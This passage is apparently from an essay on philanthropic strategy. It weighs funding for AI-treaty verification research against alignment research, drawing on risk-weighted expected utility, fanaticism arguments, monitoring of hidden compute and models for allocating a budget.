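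Supporters of Plan A also expect to get less than they ask for. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says the plan would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it, because verification and very strong transparency would "go pretty far". But very strong transparency is the part both governments have most reason to refuse. Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to claims that America or China would never agree, and challenges critics to find an alternative. He is right that positions can change quickly in an emergency, but a funder still has to estimate how likely that is.

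### Harms that could come from the research alone

A common reply to the sceptics is that research costs far less than a treaty and commits nobody to anything. The Institute for Progress recommends verification work for its "option value". This reply is a good answer to concerns about harms that only a treaty could cause, but a weaker one to concerns about leaks, surveillance and helping cheats evade verification, which could result from the research itself.

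Even a small harm of that kind can matter, because the expected benefit of a long shot is also small. By Lifland's estimates, a project that makes a working deal 0.1 percentage points more likely lowers the risk of takeover by about 0.04 percentage points. A side effect that raised the risk by the same amount would cancel the benefit.

Cooperation can leak technical knowledge to a rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. The most careful analysis of this risk for AI is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each of four research areas, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous AI everywhere,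 help the rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

| Area of joint work | Why it might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming a known fact, such as the computing power used, teaches little about building AI | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner plants a hidden flaw |
| Shared protocols | They mostly write down what everyone knows | A state steers the standards to suit its own companies |
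| Infrastructure | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | A partner uses shared computing power to build stronger AI, or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Many tests cover harmless subjects | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities help a rival; joint tests expose models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They base this on judgement rather than measurement, and one of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which has a stake in cooperation. The paper also does not try to compare the risks with the benefits. Its distinctions are still useful to a funder, since a joint project to confirm how much computing power a training run used would reveal much less than a joint test of a model's hacking skills.

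A leak would outweigh the benefit only if it gave China something valuable that it would not soon have had anyway. Even a small speedup could be enough. If each month of lost American lead raised the risk of takeover by one point, a leak that sped Chinese companies up by little more than a day would cancel the 0.04-point benefit. But American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, so a well-chosen verification project may add almost nothing to what China learns.

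**Surveillance and concentrated power.** A tool for checking a rival's data centres can also help a government watch its own citizens and companies. Friedman says Plan A would seek declarations and monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and he worries that AI could further concentrate power in China's Party-state. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains in detail how governments would see this computing but includes almost nothing on the procedures that would bind them when they permit or forbid its use. Mowshowitz replies that much effort went into limiting the restrictions and that controls on computing are not the same as authoritarian rule. His reply is fair, but it does not supply the missing procedures.

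A government would learn little about anyone's private business from a verification device that reports only the total computing power used, but a device that can read data or switch chips off would give it a powerful means of control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips and processes it for later checks, so that neither country has to trust the other's processors. Such a device could ease suspicion between states, but customers would also need assurance that nobody could use it to read their data.

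The harm would outweigh the benefit if the research gave governments a means of control that they would not otherwise have built, and courts and legislatures could not restrain its use. A funder can reduce the danger by refusing to pay for devices that collect more than a treaty needs, but a government could still change the design later.

**Guidance for violators.** Researchers have to look for ways to defeat a monitoring system to find out whether it works, and publishing the weaknesses they find would help violators. Daley therefore wants an independent panel to keep sensitive methods secret while publishing its conclusions and how certain it is of them. Bucknall and colleagues lean more toward openness. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that a partner cannot hide a way to feign compliance. The two approaches are compatible if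 engineers publish the designs but withhold newly found flaws until someone has fixed them.

The research would do net harm if violators learned more from it than inspectors did. That is unlikely for a large state, which has its own experts, and more plausible for smugglers. The greater danger may be political, since opponents of a treaty could argue against it by citing even cheating methods that would be very hard to carry out.

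### Harms that would need a treaty

**False assurance.** A government might slow its own work because it trusts a monitoring system that has missed a secret programme. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that monitors could find most facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if nobody tried to hide them. If facilities were actively concealed, monitors could not rule out ones with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do roughly 10²⁷ operations, about a hundred times as many as the training run in the earlier example.

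Gan's model shows how a system can deter cheating without giving much assurance. At the start of a pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make compliance the better choice. But a follower that advanced anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, cheating would still have about an even chance of success. A president told only that the system is good enough to deter cheating could easily think it is much safer than it is.

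Governments may also fail to act on violations they find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement and keeps to the terms long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better sensors would not solve this problem.

A deal that gives false assurance would be worse than no deal if a hidden facility could produce a dangerous system and the honest side would have been better prepared without the treaty. Verification research can reduce this danger as well as add to it. For example, an official who read *How to Catch a GPU* would know not to rely on monitors to find smaller hidden facilities.

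**A slowdown that helps the less careful side.** Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and develop AI as fast as it can. Their evidence of China's intentions is indirect, mainly China's conduct in trade and other countries' violations of arms treaties. They also think inspectors cannot usefully monitor AI computing, yet they want strict controls on cloud access and on chips already in circulation. Enforcing those controls would require some of the same tools as verification, to find out where the chips are and who is using them.

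A one-sided slowdown is a worry even for people who don't share their view of China. In Gan's model, the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. Gan therefore adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before the follower overtook it. In the model, a halt of that length cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29% if only the leader stops, and to 27% if both do. But if the follower keeps racing, some American rules that slow the later stages of development make American AI safer and the world more dangerous, because the follower can catch up when the systems are most capable.

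These results assume that the danger ends when the first country builds AI that is better than human experts in every field. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%, because the rival still has to finish its own risky development. The benefit of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the leader could protect the world from the rival's unsafe AI, or the deal also made the rival improve its safety research.

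This harm would outweigh the benefit only if a treaty kept the United States waiting while China advanced undetected for long enough to overtake it. A right to withdraw reduces the danger and may make governments more willing to join. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long. But in Gan's model, the time China would need to catch up shrinks from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years. If the United States had to wait out the notice period before restarting, it would have about eight months to detect cheating that began at the start of the pause, and less than two months to detect cheating that began two years later. A treaty meant to last would need to let a country restart at once after a proven violation.

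## Whether a small chance of a large gain should decide the matter

Suppose a funder has weighed these harms and still thinks verification research would do good if governments came to want a deal. The grant will probably achieve nothing, because they probably won't. Say it has a 5% chance of doing 30 units of good, while an alignment grant of the same cost has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit. Their expected values are

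verification: 0.05 × 30 = 1.5

alignment: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

By this standard the funder should choose verification, although it has a 95% chance of failing. The usual defence of expected value is that a funder who faced this choice 1,000 times, with independent chances of success, would almost certainly do more good by taking the long shot every time. But the chance to prepare for a treaty between the United States and China may come only once or twice, and for choices that rare, some philosophers think other standards are at least as reasonable.

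### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, it treats a gamble as a series of steps up from its worst outcome. The worst outcome counts in full, since the gambler will get at least that much. Each further step counts for less, depending on how likely the gambler is to reach it. With the outcomes ordered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the formula is

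REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here u(x) is the value of an outcome, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The formula gives ordinary expected value if r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², an unlikely benefit gets a weight much smaller than its probability.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. For someone who squares the probabilities, it is worth

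1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

and the stable job is clearly better. Buchak argues that both people are rational, because they may care to different degrees about what happens if things go badly.

Squaring also reverses the ranking of the two grants:

verification: 0.05² × 30 = 0.075

alignment: 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

The verification grant would now need a payoff of more than 324 units to win, compared with 18 under expected value. Even a much milder aversion to risk changes the answer. If r(p) = p^1.2, the verification grant is worth 0.82 and the alignment grant 0.88.

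The case for a funder avoiding risk is less clear when other people bear the consequences. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may avoid risk in their own affairs but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, disagrees, and thinks a moral choice should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, with extra weight for the more cautious. Since experiments suggest that few people are neutral about risk, his view would usually require some caution.

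### Ignoring tiny chances

A cautious funder of Buchak's kind would still accept terrible odds for a big enough prize. Squaring a one-in-a-million chance makes it one in a trillion, but a prize worth more than a trillion units would still beat a certain gain of one unit. Some philosophers would rule out such bets by ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of this view, calls it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714.

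Part of Monton's case is that we only live once. A person who keeps taking one-in-a-billion bets will almost certainly die before winning one, so the long-run defence of expected value doesn't help them. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this matters less in morality than in self-interest. How well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

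Discounting also has a technical problem, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely one describes it. "A treaty" might have a 5% chance, but each exact text, signed on a particular day by particular officials, has almost none. A funder who described the future in enough detail would have to ignore every outcome. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. They think even this version has implausible results.

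Discounting tiny chances might not change as much as its supporters hope. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, many people resist the case for helping distant generations because it seems to depend on tiny chances of enormous gains. Kosonen argues that the case survives even if we discount such chances. Discounting does protect people from "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return, but is almost certainly lying.

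### Why no theory escapes

Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, is the view that however large a certain gain is, and however small a gamble's chance of success, some finite prize would make the gamble better. He admits that this seems absurd, but he distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

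Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a 90% chance of saving two. It would be odd if that preference changed when the number of lives in both options was multiplied by a million, since each life matters as much as before. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept such reversals or let tiny changes in probability make an enormous difference to a gamble's value.

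Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result, which they introduce with a story. You are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. You accept, and he then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living through the night is less than one in 10²¹.

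The proof follows the same steps. Start with a certain gain. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, there is a second gamble that is better than the certain gain, a third that is better than the second, and so on. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If "better than" carries along the chain, the last gamble is better than the certain gain you started with. Every theory must therefore accept one of three things:

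- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Any certain gain is worth giving up for a tiny enough chance of something big enough.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the first two. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite good, so a funder might have to worry more about finding a route to infinite value than about AI. The most natural timid theory sets a limit on how good things can get, so the value of helping millions of people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit, and therefore on what happened long ago in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar point about ancient Egypt, which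 nothing we do now can change.

A funder who rejects expected value because it leads to fanaticism will have to accept something else that seems wrong. If the choice between verification and alignment is an ordinary one, this is a reason not to let extreme cases settle it.

### How small the chances are

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 5–20% chance of a deal is far higher than the odds in these puzzles. The odds facing the devil's customer would fall below 5% after about 3,000 of the 50,000 trades. People routinely insure their homes against events much less likely than that, and this isn't considered fanatical.

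Suppose 100 equal grants would together make a working deal one percentage point more likely. On the figures derived earlier from Lifland's estimates, a deal lowers the risk of an AI takeover by about 37 points. The whole programme would therefore have about a 1 in 270 chance of preventing a takeover, and each grant about a 1 in 27,000 chance. A funder who ignored any chance below 1 in 10,000 would approve of the programme but refuse every grant in it.

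One donor went through a calculation of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum to explain a preference for malaria nets over AI safety. The donor started with a 6% chance that AI destroys the world, and assumed that some set of measures could remove 10% of that risk. There was then a 10% chance of identifying the measures and a 10% chance of carrying them out:

0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00006

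With a chance of about 1 in 17,000 of saving 8 billion lives, the effort would save about 480,000 lives on average. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the AI safety effort would save more lives per dollar if it cost less than about $1.92 billion in total. The donor thought the chances of identifying the measures and carrying them out were well below 10%, and chose the nets.

If the effort did cost $1.92 billion, a $1 million share of it would have about a 1 in 32 million chance of saving the world. It would save 250 lives on average, the same as $1 million worth of nets. The share is about 2,000 times less likely to succeed than the whole effort, but its cost is smaller by the same factor. The lower chance therefore matters only to a funder who ignores small chances or gives them less than their full weight, not to one who maximises expected value.

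Such a funder has good reason to consider the effort as a whole. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe or a risky project. A safe project saves two lives but also does a little harm. A risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. If each donor dislikes the risk of saving nobody, both will choose safe projects. Together they will save four lives and do some harm, although two risky projects would have been certain to save four lives and do no harm. Greaves and colleagues add that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to very similar problems.

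Funders of verification could make the same mistake. Suppose two teams are developing different inspection devices. Beijing is sure to accept one of them, but nobody knows which. Two funders who each wanted to be sure of achieving something might both fund safer projects instead, leaving the negotiators with neither device.

The objection is that a funder controls only its own grant. If the other 99 grants will go ahead anyway, refusing the hundredth gives up only a 1 in 27,000 chance of preventing a takeover. It is also unclear which projects to group together. Greaves and colleagues ask why Rio and Renzo should consider the results of their two projects together but not those of everyone else's. Almost any project can be made to look promising by grouping it with enough others. A useless device would share in a 1 in 270 chance of success if it were counted as part of "verification", and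 would look even better if it were counted as part of "AI safety".

Group probabilities are therefore useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but not for choosing between grants. If someone objects that a 1 in 27,000 chance is too small to bother with, a funder has a good answer if the grant belongs to a programme with a reasonable chance of success. But the grant may still add nothing to that programme, so the funder also has to estimate its marginal value.

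Wilkinson's reply to Monton is also weaker here than for philanthropy in general, because grants that prepare for the same treaty tend to fail together.

The objection to tiny chances applies to alignment as well. A training method may have a 90% chance of improving a model's behaviour in tests, but one grant's chance of preventing a takeover is still very small. If a grant cuts the risk under Plan D by a tenth of a percentage point, and there is a 50% chance of Plan D happening, the grant has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a takeover. That would be an excellent grant, but it would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity keeps control of AI. Someone who refuses to act on such odds should turn down both grants and buy malaria nets instead, as the donor on the forum did.

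### The fate of the world and one's own record

People who say they are "risk averse" about long shots may mean different things. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes three attitudes: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting not to have acted in vain, and disliking unknown probabilities.

The comparison of 0.075 with 0.81 was about the funder's own record. It used what each grant might achieve and squared the probabilities, but left out the state of the world at the time. The table adds that information, keeping the same odds and gains and assuming that governments seek a deal when disaster threatens.

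| State of the world | Probability | Neither grant | Verification grant | Alignment grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster threatens, and governments want a deal | 5% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Disaster threatens, and they refuse one | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No disaster threatens | 90% | 100 | 100 | 101 |

The verification grant raises the probability of an outcome worth at least 30 from 90% to 95%. For a funder who squares probabilities, the gain is (0.95² − 0.9²) × 30, or about 2.8. The alignment grant raises the value of the best outcome from 100 to 101, which the same funder counts as a gain of 0.9² × 1, or 0.81.

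| How the funder judges | Verification grant | Alignment grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Averse to risk in its own record | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| Averse to risk in the state of the world | 2.8 | 0.81 |

A funder that is cautious about whether its own work achieves anything will favour alignment, while one that is equally cautious about how the world turns out will favour verification. A long shot that helps when things would otherwise go worst is like fire insurance, which a cautious homeowner buys even though it will probably never pay out.

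Pettigrew reports that Buchak drew a similar distinction in a 2019 lecture. Using her own theory, she argued that averting extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, which should in turn take priority over raising the chance of a wonderful future. A treaty that prevents a catastrophe is like insurance, and a cautious funder should value it more than a treaty that mainly makes a good future better, which is more like a lottery ticket.

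The table favours verification partly by assuming that the political window opens only when disaster threatens. If it opened only in the good state, where the grant would raise 100 to 130, the gain to a cautious funder would fall back to 0.075. Kokotajlo and Alexander expect a deal to follow a scare, but a world whose leaders are frightened enough to negotiate may be safer than one where nobody is paying attention.

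The other favourable assumption is that alignment research helps only when nothing is going wrong. But Greenblatt recommends it because it could help a few worried employees under Plan D, when there is no treaty and a takeover is quite likely.

If both grants work by making a takeover less likely, much of the disagreement about risk disappears. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60%, and one grant would raise it to 60.04% and the other to 60.02%. If a takeover would be equally bad in either case, the first grant is better by expected value. It is also better for someone who squares the probabilities, because 0.6004² is greater than 0.6002². The funder needs to know only which grant lowers the chance of a takeover more, and does not have to choose a theory of risk.

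This follows from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Greaves and colleagues argue that anyone whose only concern is the good of the world must prefer the dominant option. A funder who is cautious about its own record sometimes will not. In a version of their example, a coin toss decides how well the world goes:

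| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option B is better for the world because it offers even chances of 10 and 21, while option A offers even chances of 10 and 20. But a donor who picks A is certain to add 10, while one who picks B adds either nothing or 21. A donor who is averse enough to the risk of making no difference will choose A and leave the world with worse prospects than B would.

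Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting a record of achievement is not benevolence, though people often mistake it for benevolence. They do not say that the desire is wrong. A person might reasonably want a meaningful life, and a researcher who spends ten years on a device that nobody uses has lost something real. The distinction between benevolence and wanting achievement matters particularly to a foundation, which exists to benefit others and has no career of its own.

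However, caution about the world can also count against preventing catastrophe. Pettigrew imagines a charity working to secure a long and happy future for humanity. Donations to it lower the chance of early extinction and mostly raise the chance of a good future, but they also slightly raise the chance of a long, miserable one in which a small oligarchy enslaves most people. If donors give enough extra weight to the worst case, they should prefer extinction. In a later version of the argument, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he notes that many readers will take this conclusion to show that a premise is false, but he remains agnostic.

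*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that people who fear a terrible future could try to prevent it directly instead of trying to end humanity. A cautious funder of verification who thinks lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction therefore has more reason to favor strict limits on what monitoring devices can collect, even if those limits make the devices somewhat less capable.

### Probabilities nobody can measure

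A funder might accept all this and still object that the 5% is made up, since there is no record of past AI treaties from which to estimate how often they happen. The donor on the forum showed how easily such numbers can change. An earlier version of the post assumed that the measures would remove 1% of the risk. After a commenter found a mistake in the arithmetic, the donor changed this to 10%, explaining that an overall chance of 1 in 1,000 felt about as plausible as 1 in 10,000. The commenter also made the more basic objection that splitting a claim into steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability can produce almost any answer, depending on how one splits it.

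One response is to use a range. Suppose the verification grant's chance of success is somewhere between 1% and 9%, and the alignment grant's is between 85% and 95%. The expected value is then between 0.3 and 2.7 for verification, and between 0.85 and 0.95 for alignment. In a common model of how people choose in such cases, which Greaves and colleagues describe, the funder takes a weighted average of the two ends:

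value = (1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value

Here α measures how much the funder dislikes unknown probabilities. At α = 0.5, verification again has a value of 1.5 and alignment 0.9. Alignment has the higher value only if α is above about 0.76, which is a strong dislike. On stricter views, neither grant is better if some probabilities in the range favour verification and others favour alignment.

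But the range of 85–95% is reasonable only if the unit of good is a better result in tests. Nobody knows how likely today's methods are to work in much more capable systems. If the alignment grant had a 20–95% chance of doing its 1 unit of good, its expected value would be between 0.2 and 0.95. Verification would then be the better choice at every value of α, even for a funder who looked only at the worst case. A funder who dislikes unknown probabilities has reason to prefer alignment only to the extent that its probabilities are better known.

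As with risk, it matters whether the funder dislikes uncertainty about its own effect or about the fate of the world. Greaves and colleagues point out that the chance of human extinction is already very uncertain, and that there is no particular reason to think trying to lower it makes it more uncertain. An inspection regime might even reduce the uncertainty, since governments would know more about what their rivals were building.

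A funder who leaves the numbers out still has to guess. In the original example, verification has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 3%, because 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. Anyone who accepts the estimates of 30 and 0.9 but rejects verification on expected value is assuming that the chance is below 3%, and writing down their estimate of the chance lets other people challenge it.

The 3% should be compared with how much the research raises the chance of a deal, not with the 5–20% chance of the deal itself. If research raised the chance of a deal from 10% to 12%, the gain would be 2 percentage points, and alignment would be the better choice. If it raised the chance from 10% to 15%, verification would be better. Even an expert in AI and diplomacy could easily be unsure which of these is closer to the truth, and a funder who is equally unsure may not want to put all its money into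 either kind of research.

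## Whether to split the money, and in what proportions

For most donors, being unsure which of two causes is better is no reason to give to both. The economist Steven Landsburg, in *Giving your all* (1997), argued that a donor who cares only about the people a charity helps should choose the worthiest cause and give it everything. A donor might plan to give $100 to the relief agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a friend gave $100 to CARE first, the donor would still give to CARE. The donor's own $100 does no more to solve the problem CARE works on than the friend's did, so it is no better a reason to switch to the American Cancer Society.

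The argument has a short mathematical form. Let U(x, y) be the good that two causes do when they have x and y dollars. A donor who adds small amounts dx and dy raises the total by about

∂U/∂x × dx + ∂U/∂y × dy

If dx + dy is fixed, this sum is largest when the whole gift goes to the cause with the larger derivative. Uncertainty doesn't change this, because U can be an expected value that already includes the donor's doubts.

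This assumes the gift is too small to noticeably change the value of the next dollar, which is true even of fairly large gifts to small fields. If verification received only $10 million a year and its returns were logarithmic, a gift of $100,000 would lower the value of the next dollar by about 1%. Holden Karnofsky wanted his own foundation to spread its money widely, but he did not recommend spreading money to someone giving $100,000 a year.

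Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected that a person's total giving isn't fixed, since someone moved by two appeals may give more than someone who has to choose between them. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, thought one charity was best for a single gift, but conceded that playing safe in the short term might keep a donor from losing the motivation to give at all. Both points are about individual psychology, so they matter much less to a foundation that has already set aside its money.

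### Equal value at the margin

A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars is large enough to change how much good an additional dollar does in a field. Its first grants go to the best teams, and later ones go to weaker teams or to projects that matter less. It should keep moving money from the field where the last dollar does less good to the field where it does more, until the last dollar does equal good in both. If the last dollar still does more good in one field when that field has all the money, the foundation should fund only that field.

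To turn this rule into proportions, a funder needs to know how fast returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in a field with many dissimilar problems, progress tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so each doubling of the money produces roughly the same gain. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though possibly for other reasons.

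If both fields have logarithmic returns, a funder with a budget B chooses x for verification and y for alignment to maximise

a × ln x + b × ln y, where x + y = B

The last dollar does a/x of good in verification and b/y in alignment. Setting these equal gives

x = B × a/(a + b) and y = B × b/(a + b)

Suppose doubling the money for verification would make a working deal half a percentage point more likely. If a deal lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 37 points, as in the earlier calculation from Lifland's estimates, the doubling would lower the risk by 0.185 points. Suppose doubling the money for alignment would lower the risk by 0.74 points. Then a/b is 1/4, and verification should get 20% of the budget, or $200 million out of $1 billion.

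If verification had only $50 million of that billion, the next dollar would do 4.75 times as much good there as in alignment ((1/50) ÷ (4/950)). A funder could therefore believe alignment matters four times as much and still give the next grant to verification.

The 20% figure assumes logarithmic returns, but some evidence suggests that returns often diminish more slowly. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would achieve about twice as much. That matches the power of 0.3 that Cook and Corlouer assumed for safety research, since 10^0.3 is about 2. A commenter on Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023) who worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported an estimate that a 10% increase in spending on the health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell lowered the value of the next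 dollar by only 3.8%.

If two fields have budgets x and y, and the value of the next dollar in each falls in proportion to its budget raised to the power −η, the best split is x/y = (a/b)^(1/η). Here a/b is the ratio of the two fields' marginal values when their budgets are equal, and is 1/4 throughout the table.

| How returns diminish | η | Verification's share |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 1 | 20% |
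| As Karnofsky guessed for causes such as AI risk | 0.7 | 12% |
| With the square root of spending | 0.5 | 6% |
| As estimated for GiveWell's charities | 0.38 | 2.5% |

The more slowly returns diminish, the closer a large funder comes to following Landsburg's advice. If verification were the field with the fourfold advantage, the same calculation would give it between 80% and 97.5% of the money. A funder whose returns diminish slowly needs to be much surer which field is better, because nearly all its money will go to the field it picks.

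Returns may also diminish at different rates in the two fields, though nobody has measured this in either. Cotton-Barratt says returns can be better than logarithmic when a field is very new, and cites a study that found a square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. That would favour verification as budgets grow. But the Open Philanthropy commenter pointed out that returns diminish more slowly in a cause that contains many smaller ones, since money can move on to the next. This favours alignment, which is the broader field.

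### If verification needs a minimum sum

The logarithmic formula treats the first dollar in a field as the most valuable, which is wrong for a project that produces nothing until it has a full team and a laboratory. Suppose verification does no good until spending x reaches a minimum m, and does a × ln(x/m) of good above it. The budget is still $1 billion and a/b is still 1/4, with a = 1 and b = 4.

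Moving $200 million from alignment to verification reduces the value of alignment work by 4 × ln(1000/800), or about 0.89. If the minimum is $50 million, verification gains ln(200/50), or about 1.39, and the split is worth making. If the minimum is $100 million, verification gains only 0.69, and the funder should give it nothing. The break-even minimum is about $82 million.

If verification and cooperation research needs at least $100 million to achieve anything, the last dollar still does equal good in both fields when that research gets $200 million and alignment gets $800 million. This split passes the usual test but is worse than giving everything to alignment. Giving verification and cooperation research $50 million would be worse than either plan, since it would take money from alignment and buy nothing. A funder who suspects a threshold therefore has to compare whole plans as well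 as marginal dollars.

How much this matters depends on the size of the threshold. If a prototype would persuade a government to pay for the rest, the threshold might be close to Longview Philanthropy's suggested seed grant of $2 million to $10 million. A $10 million threshold hardly affects the decision in this example.

The minimum also applies to the combined money from all funders. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* notes that the first seed money can be far more important than later donations, because it determines whether a project starts. If a programme needs $80 million and other funders have promised $70 million, the last $10 million is worth far more than its one-eighth share of the budget, but it is worth nothing if no one else will contribute.

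Cook and Corlouer found a similar effect in their model, where the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. A funder with $40 billion, ten times the standard budget, spent at a much higher rate to reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while a funder with $400 million saved in order to reach it later. Going from $400 million to $4 billion multiplied the model's measure of success by about 3.4, while going from $4 billion to $40 billion multiplied it by only about 2.1.

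### Why an investor's reasons carry over poorly

Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. In 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?*, Carl Shulman showed how large this effect is. The founding teams of venture-backed American start-ups made $9.2 million on average, but two thirds made less than $1 million. For someone with an ordinary dislike of financial risk, the gamble was worth about the same as a guaranteed $0.9 million.

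Someone who plans to give the money away has much less reason to avoid risk. The tenth vaccine a donor buys helps a child as much as the first did, while a tenth pair of shoes does little for its owner. Shulman concluded that a donor can often treat $1,000 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of $10,000, as long as the gift is not large compared with the cause. Karnofsky made a similar point about foundations, which face no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy if their grants achieve nothing.

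Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, found a gap in this reasoning. Donors hold similar investments, so when one gains 10%, the others probably do too. The best projects then soon have all the money they can use, so a small donor's extra dollar does less good in years when investments do well, even though that donor's own gift hardly changes the cause's total funding. Christiano concluded that donors should consider how closely an investment's returns track other donors' wealth, but have little reason to smooth their own returns.

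Trammell takes the point further and thinks most donors should invest about as cautiously as other people do, but he still assumes that a donor should maximise the expected amount of good. He argues that markets make donors rich when money is least useful, which has little bearing on whether a foundation should prefer an alignment grant to a verification grant. Snowden dissents less, accepting only reasons for splitting that are consistent with maximising expected welfare, and thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grantmakers.

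For grants, the most useful part of this debate is its attention to other people's projects. Verification grants tend to fail together, but that alone does not lower their expected value. Their combined value depends on how the projects affect each other's worth. Two devices are worth less than twice as much as one if inspectors need only one, and more than twice as much if neither works alone.

### Safeguards that fail together

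Two safeguards are worth more together if one is likely to work when the other fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough to prevent a disaster by itself. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail in the same circumstances.

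Researchers compared seven leading alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They tentatively concluded that many techniques share the same weaknesses. They therefore think the field should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons than the others over one that fails less often.

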